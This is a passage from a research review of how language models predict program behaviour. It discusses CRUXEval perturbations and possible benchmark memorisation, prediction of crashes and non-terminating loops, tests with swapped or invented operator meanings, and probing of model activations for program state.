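| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9% | 62.9% | 29.7% | 1.0% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% | 93.8% |

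For most models, the new inputs were about as easy as the old ones. The eleven open models' scores fell by 1.1 percentage points on average and Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall, but GPT-5.2's fell by almost 20 points.

Spiess and colleagues treat GPT-5.2's fall from 99% to 56% as a sign that its understanding is much less reliable than the benchmark suggests. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, since a model has ten chances to fail on the strict measure and only one on the original item. GPT-5 Nano also drops, from 97% to 83%, although its individual answers were no worse on new inputs. It is fairer to compare the original scores with the last column.

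GPT-5.2 was right on all ten inputs for 384 programs, or 56% of them. If its errors had been random, that figure would have been about 10%. If it had got either every input right or every input wrong on each program, the figure would have been 79.6%, the same as its accuracy. The actual figure is between the two, so its failures cluster in particular programs. On the other 300 programs it was right a little over half the time, so a correct answer on one input is very weak evidence that it will be right on another.

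The strict measure can also reverse a ranking. The smallest DeepSeek R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right on 37.5% of new inputs, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B. But it got only 4.4% of the programs completely right, against Llama's 11.8%. This may be because the DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning, makes occasional mistakes on most programs, while Llama handles a few simple programs reliably and fails on the rest.

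Clustering doesn't show what makes a program hard. Some operations may be hard for language models. *Debugging code world models* (2026) examined CWM, a Meta model trained on records of running programs, which scored 85% on CRUXEval's output task. Text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Language models read text in chunks that often contain several letters, and Gu and colleagues suspected that this contributed to GPT-4's mistakes with strings. A model could follow every branch and loop correctly and still miscount letters on nearly every input to the same program.

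### What happened to GPT-5.2

Spiess and colleagues also changed the wording of the same programs. In one comparison, they replaced the names with common but irrelevant ones from other projects. In another, they changed the syntax by swapping operands, swapping the branches of an `if` statement, converting between `for` and `while` loops, or inserting code with no effect. While studying a different problem, they also gave the models the original programs with new instructions to pay attention to types and possible errors. The table shows all these results.

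| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Input | 96.6% | 79.6% | 99.4% |
| Names | 93.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| Syntax | 87.9% | 76.4% | 95.8% |
| Instructions | 97.1% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| Instructions and input | 96.9% | 76.0% | 99.3% |

The rows for names and syntax come from a separate comparison, where unedited programs scored within half a point of the first row.

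New names lowered the 14 models' scores by 4.3 points on average, or 2.8 without GPT-5.2. This drop was much smaller than the drops in matching programs to descriptions or finding faults, as one would expect if models rely less on names when the code fully determines the answer. GPT-5 Nano's score did not fall on new inputs but fell 9 points on new syntax. It seems to have been computing its answers, but with more difficulty when the same computation was written in an unusual way.

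GPT-5.2's score, by contrast, fell from 99% to between 76% and 80% whatever the researchers changed, even when they changed only the instructions. Under the new instructions, it did no better on the original inputs than on the new ones, so the original inputs weren't easier. The model's ordinary ability on these programs seems to have been a little under 80%, so what needs explaining is why it scored 99% before the changes.

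Memorised answers would explain it. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, and GPT-5.2's training data runs to the end of August 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page. The model could have seen the programs, inputs and answers together with the published instructions. If so, it would recall answers best when the whole text matched, and any change could disrupt that recall.

Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on about 140,000 examples, half of which used functions from the benchmark with different inputs. Its accuracy on the benchmark levelled off below 70%. That was a much weaker model, but the result suggests that a jump to 99% requires having seen the actual answers, not just the programs.

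Reasoning settings explain a different part of the pattern. The researchers used each company's default settings, as many developers do, and these differ. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the default reasoning effort as "none", so the model answers without working through the problem first. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page lists "medium" as the default for OpenAI models older than GPT-5.1, including GPT-5 Nano, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives "high" for Gemini 3 Pro. CRUXEval's instructions also tell the model to output only the answer, so GPT-5.2 could not work through the problem in its response either.

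Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Nano did better than its much larger relative on every changed version because OpenAI had compressed it in a way that made it less prone to overfitting. But if they ran the models with default settings, a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 Nano reasoned and the larger model didn't.

The setting alone can't explain the 99%, because GPT-5.2 presumably had the same setting throughout. But the two explanations are compatible. A model that doesn't reason has to give whatever answer it can produce immediately, which for a published item may be one it remembers. Gemini 3 Pro may have memorised just as many answers, but it could work out the answers to new items.

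The answer format is a weaker explanation. It can affect scores on this benchmark, and *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) found signs that formatting accounted for much of the difference between two very small models. But the original and new inputs called for answers in the same format, so it can't explain a gap between them. The researchers also accepted a response if any of the answers in it was right, which should have reduced the points lost to untidy formatting.

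An accidental difference between the first run and the others would produce the same pattern as memorisation. Spiess and colleagues don't report rerunning the original items. Doing so with several paraphrases of the instructions, with reasoning on and off, would distinguish the two explanations. If the model had memorised the answers, its advantage on the original items should shrink with each paraphrase while reasoning is off, and turning reasoning on should raise its score on the new inputs.

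Until someone does this, the 20-point drop is good evidence that GPT-5.2's benchmark score depended on the exact text of the items, but we can't infer much from it about what the model can do when it reasons.

A tester can also make remembered outputs less useful by asking for something other than the output. In the benchmark from *The Path Not Taken* (2026), which includes programs from CRUXEval, the model must predict which lines will run on a given input and then change the input so that the program takes a different branch. The second task requires the model to find a state-changing edit itself. The researchers acknowledge that models may still have seen the programs in training.

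### Inputs that make a program fail

Some of the altered inputs made programs crash, for example by making them look up the fifth item in a list of three. CRUXEval contains no such cases. Spiess and colleagues kept 834 of the crashing cases as a separate test, in which the right answer is the exception, the error that Python reports.

The three strongest models did badly at first, when the instructions asked for a value and didn't mention that a program might fail. GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 15% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. When the researchers added a sentence about exceptions and an example of one, the scores rose to 81%, 98% and 88%.

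Most of the failures came from how the models understood the task. In many of the original answers, the models must have given plausible values for programs that never return one. A person given the same instructions might also assume that every program finishes.

The results on ordinary inputs show whether the improvement was just a general tendency to predict errors more often. With instructions that mentioned both exceptions and types, Gemini 3 Pro named 99% of the exceptions and kept its 99% accuracy on programs that ran normally, so it could tell the two kinds of case apart. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on the ordinary inputs, predicting an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

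Programs that never stop were harder. For 36 inputs, from 11 programs, a `while` loop ran forever. Under the original instructions, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% of these cases, GPT-5 Nano 28% and GPT-5.2 none. Following the steps one at a time can never show that a loop is endless, so the reader has to notice that nothing in the loop will make its condition false in any future state of the program.

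### Longer executions and later models

If models track state step by step, they should make more errors when a program runs more steps. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions a program makes while running. A `for` loop containing an `if` with two conditions makes three decisions on each pass, so two passes make six.

Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27. It stayed between 45% and 48% for runs with 4 to 27 decisions, so the decline wasn't steady. The overall relation was weak, and Gemini 3 Pro tended to be more accurate on runs with more decisions, although it made only about 50 errors in total. The long runs also came from just 75 programs, which may have been difficult for other reasons. In *CodeGlance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that what happens during a run, such as the number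 of lines executed, affects models more consistently than the structure of the code does.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* compares short and long runs of the same program, so differences between programs don't affect the comparison. One of its programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a few counts for each character. The answer is 9 for the short input of five characters and 251,502 for the long input of 1,002 characters. The benchmark also tests predictions of several variables' values partway through the long run.

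These are the results for 400 such cases in October 2026, with no tools allowed:

| Model | Reasoning | Short input | Long input | Variables inside the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% |
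| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

The same model can appear to understand programs well or very poorly depending on its reasoning setting, which makes it more plausible that default settings lowered GPT-5.2's performance. With high reasoning, these models predict the output of real contest programs that are far longer than any in CRUXEval.

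The models still lose accuracy when only the input changes. On the Python programs, the four high-reasoning settings went from right to wrong on the longer input 339 times and from wrong to right only 26 times. Random errors would have produced roughly equal numbers. But the researchers caution that the gap does not isolate the effect of length, because the longer inputs change more than the number of steps. The questions about variables add other complications, because the model has to get every requested value right and report the values in a fixed format.

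Going from 5 characters to 1,002 is a large change in the text, unlike the small changes that Spiess and colleagues made, so none of this is a matched test of state-changing edits. A model can fail on the long input because it loses track of a long calculation, even if it understands what each step does. Small changes to inputs of the same length are more informative about whether a model computes its answers at all.

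It is less clear whether complex code causes errors independently of how long it runs. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) sorted 300 Python functions into three bands of complexity, mainly by the number of separate paths through the code and the depth of nested loops and conditions. They asked two older models to predict the functions' outputs without showing any reasoning. From the simplest band to the most complex, DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell from 94% to 53% and CodeLlama-7b's from 87% to 47%.

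All the functions in the most complex band came from two collections of harder problems, and none in the simplest band did. The decline may therefore reflect differences between the collections, such as unfamiliar library functions, as much as the structure of the code. In the October 2026 benchmark, which measured complexity by the number of paths, there was no consistent link between complexity and errors.

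The absolute scores are also puzzling. CodeLlama-7b got 76% of the 46 sampled CRUXEval functions right, but no open model that Gu and colleagues tested, including larger versions of Code Llama, scored above 44% when answering directly. The difference is large, though unusually easy functions in the sample might account for some of it.

Esfahani and colleagues also wrote one plain-language question for each of 60 functions. A third of the questions were about the function's purpose, a third were about the role of a variable, and a third were about what happens in an unusual case, such as an empty input. For example, one function shares out sweets among children, and the correct answer to a question about its variable `candies` is that it holds each child's share and that two passes over the list adjust it.

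| Question | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | CodeLlama-7b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Role of a variable | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unusual case | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Both models did best on questions about purpose, whereas Pennington's programmers made the most errors on function. Names may be part of the reason, since a name like `min_candies` largely gives away what the function is for. The questions about variables concern a variable's meaning rather than its value, so they too are closer to purpose than to state. The questions about unusual cases were the hardest, and only they require working out what the program does on a particular kind of input. But the differences amount to three or four questions per model, so they justify only a larger test of the same kind.

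### An output that belongs to another input

Mächtle and colleagues asked models whether a proposed output was right for a program's input. They took the wrong outputs from the same program's runs on other inputs, so these had the right type and style but didn't match the input given. The 12,563 test items came from Python solutions to online programming problems, and half had wrong outputs.

The researchers trained several simple text classifiers on about 148,000 similar items, including one that used only short sequences of characters or words. None scored above 54%, where guessing gives 50%, so a model that does well on this test isn't relying on crude differences in wording between right and wrong proposals.

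The large models had received no such training. From the published figures, we can calculate how often each model accepted right and wrong proposals, and from those rates, d-prime. The large models' published precision and recall are consistent with their accuracy only if the two scores are swapped, so the table uses the swapped values on the assumption that the published ones were reversed.

| Model | Accepts right outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Accuracy | d-prime |
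| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93% | 0.5% | 96% | 4.0 |
| UniXcoder, trained on the task | 86% | 23% | 82% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 4% | 74% | 1.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% | 7% | 74% | 1.6 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 9% | 73% | 1.5 |

UniXcoder, a small model for code, was eight points more accurate than Llama 3.3, but their d-prime scores show that they were equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Llama 3.3 lost points because it leaned toward rejecting outputs, including half of the right ones. UniXcoder had presumably learned where to put its cutoff from training on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. GPT-OSS 120B, the only large reasoning model in the test, did far better than the rest on both measures.

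UniXcoder learned the task from examples and doesn't write out any steps, yet it rejected 77% of the wrong outputs that really did come from the same program. It may have learned to follow short computations internally, or it may have learned rules of thumb, such as that a longer input list usually gives a larger total, which would rule out many wrong outputs without any calculation. Testing it with wrong outputs close to the right one, such as 42 or 43 when the answer is 32, would make such rules less useful.

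The researchers then tested whether they could predict which items a model would get right. They scored predictions by the chance of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. Predictions from about 300 standard measures of code, including its length and number of branches, scored 0.55 on average, and keeping only the 17 or so most useful measures for each model raised this to 0.63. A copy of UniXcoder trained on the raw text of the items reached 0.86. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that code is hard for models in regular ways, but that these mostly differ from the patterns software engineers use to measure complexity.

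Part of that difference could come from the models' caution. Llama 3.3 was right on 96% of the wrong proposals but only 51% of the right ones, so knowing whether a proposal was right would often be enough to predict whether Llama would succeed. Perfect knowledge of this alone would give a score of about 0.79. UniXcoder can partly tell right proposals from wrong ones, while measures such as program length can't. Predicting success separately for right and wrong proposals would show how much of the 0.86 reflects difficult code.

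## Changing what the symbols mean while the program stays identical

A tester can keep a program the same and change the rules of the language, for instance so that `+` means subtract. A model that relies on how code usually behaves will then give the wrong answer. Tests that reword the program or change its input leave these rules unchanged.

Take this program:

```
x = 8
y = x + 2
z = y * 3
```

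Under the usual rules, y is 10 and z is 30. Now suppose that `+` and `-` swap meanings, and so do `*` and `/`. The second line subtracts, so y is 6, and the third line divides, so z is 2. As with misleading variable names, a wrong answer suggests what caused it. A reader who ignores the new rules will answer 30. One who applies only the first swap will answer 18, and one who applies only the second will answer 3 if division drops the remainder.

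This change keeps the program's surface form but alters its textbase, because `x + 2` means subtraction under the new rules. A model can therefore fail by misreading the operation or by losing track of the values, as it can when an operator is edited.

A tester can also replace the familiar symbols with invented ones, writing `y = x ★ 2` and stating that ★ means addition. The reader still has to learn the rule but has no old meaning to suppress. Comparing results on swapped and invented symbols therefore helps separate trouble following new rules from trouble suppressing old meanings.

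### A language with its rules in the prompt

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, built PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark based on this comparison. Its programs use a simplified version of C with integers, assignments, conditions and loops. For the main task, the prompt contains the language's grammar, a full set of rules for running programs, one worked example, the program itself and an instruction to use only those rules.

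The rules come in two styles. In the small-step style, each rule describes a single step. To run `y = x + 2` when `x` is 8, one rule replaces `x` with 8, another replaces `8 + 2` with 10, and a third stores 10 in `y`. Other rules determine which part to work on next. The second style comes from the K framework, a tool for defining programming languages. K handles many of the intermediate steps itself, so this style needs 36 rules instead of 78.

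The swapped version switches plus with minus, times with divide, "and" with "or", and each comparison with its counterpart, such as `<` with `>`. The invented version replaces operators and keywords such as `while` with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models will rarely have seen.

The programs may not have stayed identical. The paper says they did in one place, but elsewhere it describes giving models "transformed" programs. In the prompt's worked example, a placeholder for the addition symbol joins two variables holding 10 and 23, and the answer is always 33. Under swapped rules, the placeholder would have to print a minus sign for the example to follow the rules. If the researchers rewrote the test programs in the same way, the second and third lines above would become `y = x - 2` and `z = y / 3`, and the answer would still be 30. A model that gives the symbols their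 usual meanings is wrong in either design, but if the programs were rewritten, the text changes and the result stays the same.

Other researchers have made smaller changes to the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes ThonPy, an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, so item 1 of the list 4, 5, 6 is 4 rather than 5. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) applies the same change to output prediction, asking about one test case under both numbering systems. Mistakes are easier to interpret because the program stays the same and only one rule changes.

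### Swapped symbols were harder than invented ones

PLSemanticsBench has three tasks: predicting the final values of all the variables, listing the rules needed to run a single statement, and writing out the whole run with every rule and intermediate state. The researchers adapted the 162 easiest programs, which have a median length of 19 lines, from published coding problems. They replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, so the names give no help.

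Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the rules. Each model had to match a rule to its description, choosing from five similar options. Most scored close to 100%, whether the symbols were standard, swapped or invented. Misunderstanding the notation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the later results.

They tested eleven models, none newer than 2025. Seven were reasoning models, and the other four answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often some of these models predicted every final value correctly on the easiest programs.

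| Model | K rules: standard | K rules: swapped | K rules: invented | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 26% | 6% | 8% | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78% | 2% | 38% | 65% | 3% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
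| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

For most of these models, symbols with swapped meanings were much harder than invented symbols. If the only problem were following unfamiliar rules, the two should have been about equally hard, so the old meanings must have interfered.

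The results with step-by-step reasoning support this. It raised the four ordinary models' scores by 36 to 52 points under standard rules. Under swapped rules, it lowered their scores in seven of eight comparisons, though all of these scores were under 10%. A model that works through a program using the usual meanings will reach the usual answer more reliably, and that answer is wrong under swapped rules.

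The most direct evidence would be how many wrong answers matched the answer the usual rules give, such as 30 for the three-line program. Thimmaiah and colleagues don't report that number.

How well a model overrides this habit seems to depend heavily on how the new rules are written. QwQ scored 71% with swapped K rules and only 7% with swapped small-step rules, although both describe the same language. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules. The researchers ran each reasoning model three times, and its scores varied far too little between runs for chance to explain these gaps.

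Even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with harder programs. On 165 randomly generated ones, with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under standard rules. Swapping the symbols lowered this to 26% with K rules and 39% with small-step rules, while invented symbols lowered it to 49% and 47%, respectively. The extra chances for error in a longer run can't fully explain these drops, because swapping lowered Gemini's score by only 7 to 9 points on another set of programs that ran for nearly as many steps. A language model had translated that set from contest solutions. The random programs are much longer and more tangled, which may leave the model less capacity to retain unusual rules.

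Swapping usually did less harm when models only had to list the rules for one statement. QwQ's small-step score on that task fell from 49% to 44%, while its score on final values fell from 98% to 7%. A model can find the rule for `x + 2` by looking for a plus sign, without understanding what the rule does, and some statements contain no swapped symbols at all. The smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that QwQ understood the new operations but failed to carry them out. The third task, writing out a whole run, was too hard to be informative. Only four models ever did it correctly, and the best score was 35%.

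The invented letters might have been hard simply because they made the text longer. Models often have to split rare letters into several tokens, and on the random programs this roughly doubled the length of the text. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore retested GPT-4o-mini with invented symbols that each took one token, and its scores fell slightly instead of rising. That makes text length an unlikely explanation, at least for this model. Puzzlingly, though, the retest gives a score of 18% for the original letters with K rules and step-by-step reasoning, while the main results give 38%.

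### Predicting whether a program will fail

Long answers give a model many chances to go wrong for reasons unrelated to the rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks for a much shorter answer, using the same C-like language and the same two styles of rule. The model predicts whether a program runs to the end or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule describes the error.

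They started from 491 working programs and made five broken versions of each. One version has a `break` outside any loop, and another has a `continue` there. The others divide by zero, take a remainder with zero as the divisor, or use an undeclared variable. Random guessing scores about 17%.

The models were all open ones with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are some of their scores on the short, human-written programs:

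| Model | K rules: standard | K rules: swapped | K rules: invented | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | 90% | 75% | 32% | 87% | 78% | 45% |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 79% | 91% | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct | 70% | 57% | 39% | 92% | 71% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99% | 81% | 72% | 97% | 78% | 68% |
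| DeepSeek R1 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% | 98% | 71% | 88% |

Here the median drop across all the models was 32 points for invented symbols and 19 for swapped ones. The apparent contradiction with the earlier study probably comes from a difference in how many of the questions depend on the changed symbols.

Marinov and colleagues rewrote the programs to fit the new rules. Under swapped rules, a division by zero such as `3045 / 0` is written `3045 * 0`. A model that still treats `*` as multiplication predicts that the program runs. But swapping doesn't affect `break`, `continue`, the remainder symbol or variable declarations, so a model that ignored the swapped rules could still be right about five of the six kinds of program, or 83%.

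No model scored above 81% with swapped symbols on any set of programs. Even the best scores are what we would expect from models that never applied the swapped rules. Marinov and colleagues also found that swapping lowered accuracy on division by zero, the one error whose symbol had changed. Some models scored well below 83%, but reading symbols the usual way could cause other mistakes too. For instance, a model that misreads a comparison this way may predict that a loop containing the error never runs.

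The invented symbols replaced `break` and `continue` as well as the arithmetic signs, so they affected four of the five kinds of error. The larger drop is therefore not evidence that learning new symbols is harder than overriding old ones.

The effect of step-by-step reasoning is easier to interpret, because the questions are the same with and without it. With K rules, it raised Ministral 3 14B's score from 32% to 91% on invented symbols, but only from 75% to 79% on swapped symbols. Writing out the steps seems to help a model apply a new symbol much more than it helps the model drop an old meaning.

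The scoring was also strict. In one five-line program, DeepSeek R1 32B recognised that taking a remainder by zero was an error, but its answer counted as wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. More often, the model said that a broken program would run. It made that mistake 549 times on the human-written programs, across all versions of the rules.

A better test would show models `3045 / 0` and `3045 * 0` under both sets of rules, so that the expressions stay the same but the correct answers reverse. A model that ignored the rules would get both items right under standard rules and both wrong under swapped ones.

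### Swapped functions in Python

An earlier experiment put the redefinition inside the program. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used lines like this:

```
len, print = print, len
```

In Python, `len` normally measures length and `print` displays output. After an assignment swaps the two names, `len` displays output and `print` measures length. Python's rules haven't changed, so a model only needs to detect the unusual assignment and keep track of it.

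The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put such a line before each one. They compared the probabilities each model gave to two versions of the function's body: the original, which was now wrong, and a corrected one with the two names exchanged. Every model gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. In some families, including the original GPT-3 models, this bias was stronger in the larger models.

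Probability is a harsh test here, because the original body looks like ordinary code and the corrected one looks bizarre. But chat models also did badly when the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models were right 10 to 18% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were systematically choosing the familiar code.

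No study appears to have repeated this test on later models. The closest evidence is in *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026), which redefined symbols in short logic problems. On the questions with redefinitions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each scored 86%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71%. Those percentages match six and five correct answers out of seven, so they show that later models often accept a redefinition, but they don't give a reliable failure rate.

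In one question, AB meant "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B", and the models had to simplify AB + A′B. The plus sign means "or" and A′ means "not A". The expression is always true under the new definition, but ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, which is correct under the usual one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in a different way. The question defined a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, the opposite of its normal behavior. The model detected the conflict and used the normal definition instead. As with programs edited to do something unusual, testers should state in the prompt that the odd definition is deliberate.

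### Reliance on habit, or difficulty suppressing it

A person told that plus means minus would probably slip sometimes, especially in a hurry, even if they fully understood the rule. Neither of the studies with swapped operators tested people, so we don't know how much their scores would drop. A model that slips like this has a different problem from one that never understands the new rule, although both may get the same score.

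The pattern of scores and mistakes can help tell them apart. In this table, "high" means close to the model's score under standard rules.

| Swapped symbols | Invented symbols | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The model follows the rules it is given |
| Low, and wrong answers match the usual rules | High | It reads familiar symbols by habit |
| Lower, and wrong answers mix old and new meanings | High | It accepts the new rules but sometimes slips |
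| Low | Low | It has trouble applying any new rules |
| High | Low | It has trouble with unfamiliar symbols, or few questions depend on the swapped ones |

On short programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the first row, and GPT-4o-mini fits the fourth when it answers directly. DeepSeek R1 32B and GPT-5-mini could fit the second or third, and we could only tell which by looking at their wrong answers. For models that answered directly, the exit-code scores look most like the last row because most of the questions didn't depend on the swapped symbols.

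*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) suggests that a model can follow a new definition of an ordinary word and then stop following it. The study told Qwen2.5-14B to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", then asked it to complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. But adding one sentence that used "mouse" normally made the model favour "mouse" again.

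A model of the same family and size (14 billion parameters) scored 6% or less in PLSemanticsBench when the rules were swapped. Perhaps familiar-looking code brings back the old meanings in the same way, though nobody has tested this directly.

To find out where a model fails, a tester could split the task in two. The model first translates the program into ordinary notation, turning `x + 2` into `x - 2`, and then runs the translation in a separate session. If it can do each part separately but fails when it must combine them, it probably has trouble suppressing the old meaning while it calculates. If the translation is wrong, the model did not understand the rule.

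High scores on invented symbols also need checking, because a model could guess what a symbol means without reading the rules. In a loop that ends with `i = (i ★ 1)`, for example, ★ almost certainly adds. To detect such guessing, the tester could make ★ subtract in half of the programs. This would also show whether swapped symbols, such as a plus sign that subtracts, are hard because of the symbols themselves or because they make programs behave strangely. If strange behaviour is the problem, a subtracting ★ should be just as hard as a subtracting plus sign.

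A model can score low on swapped symbols and still have a situation model. If it answers 30 to the three-line program, it may have tracked every value correctly but applied the symbols' usual operations. QwQ probably did something like this when its score fell from 98% to 7%. A high score is stronger evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have scored 98% by reading the swapped symbols in the usual way, so on short programs it must have used the new rules.

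## Looking for program state in activations and written traces

A model that tracks every value but applies the wrong operations can give the same answer as one that recalls a familiar program's usual result. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at what the model computes before it answers. They can record its activations, the numbers that each layer of its network passes to the next. Many models also write out a program's state step by step, and researchers can check and edit these traces.

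### Reading a value with a probe

A language model turns each token of a program into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. A researcher can test whether these lists contain a variable's value by running the model on many programs and recording the lists at a chosen layer and position. The researcher also executes the programs to get the true values, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the value from the numbers, and tests it on new programs. For the function that adds up prices above 10, a successful probe would predict that `total` is 12 after the third price.

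That result would not show whether the model or the probe had computed the 12. Activations also carry the program's text and input, so a powerful probe could learn to extract those and run the program itself. A linear probe can do much less calculation because it only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds the results, but it may miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

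Control tasks estimate how much a probe can learn by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in 2019 for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have represented these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. High accuracy on the real labels is convincing evidence that the model represents parts of speech only if accuracy on the random labels is much lower.

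A probe can also pick up a property that only correlates with the one it is meant to read. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared several methods, including probes, for predicting whether a program is correct without running it. Predictions carried over from one benchmark to another largely because the methods recognised problems the model tended to get wrong. The methods were much less able to rank different solutions to the same problem. A probe for `total` could similarly learn that longer lists of prices have larger totals, so the new programs should include some that break such patterns.

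### A robot whose path never appears in the text

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a setting simple enough to check every state: Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their grid had 64 squares. Five commands move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. The programs had no loops or conditions, so each command produced exactly one new state.

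Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each training text contained five grids before the program ran, the same grids afterwards, and then the program, but none of the states in between. They trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in these texts. Given new sets of grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

They recorded the model's activations as it wrote and trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe averaged 82% accuracy on these three features. Over the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

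But the activations might have held only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to execute those commands itself. Random labels could not rule this out, because a probe that ran the commands and a probe that read the states from the activations would both succeed on the true states and fail on random ones.

Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the commands meant, as in the tests with swapped operators, but only for the probe. They took the programs that the model had already written and worked out where the robot would have gone if left and right had been swapped. Then they trained a new probe to find these states in the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. They also tried a more extreme version that gave all five commands new meanings.

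| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the model itself represented the states. Their evidence is the gaps between the results for the original meanings and those for the alternatives, which are much smaller than the 82% might suggest. The reassigned commands produced the larger gaps, but four of them turned the robot, compared with two in the original language. The robot's direction may therefore have been harder to work out, regardless of what the activations contained.

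Swapping left and right is the fairer comparison because it keeps the number of turns the same. It lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, but this may understate the difference. Away from obstacles, the swapped path mirrors the original, so a probe could get the swapped state by reflecting the true one.

The prompt could also have favoured the original meanings, because it contained the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under those meanings. If the activations carried a copy of that information, it would help a probe for the original states more than one for the swapped states. Comparing the probes on programs that the model got wrong would help to check this, since those programs don't lead to the final grids in the prompt.

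### Replacing a value

Probing also can't show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. A model could compute `total` and still answer from memory. To find out, a researcher has to alter the activations and check whether the answer changes.

Campos and colleagues compare interchange interventions to debugging. A programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same line, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the result changes as it should, the variable controls it. A language model has no named variables, so the researcher copies some of its activations from one run into the other instead.

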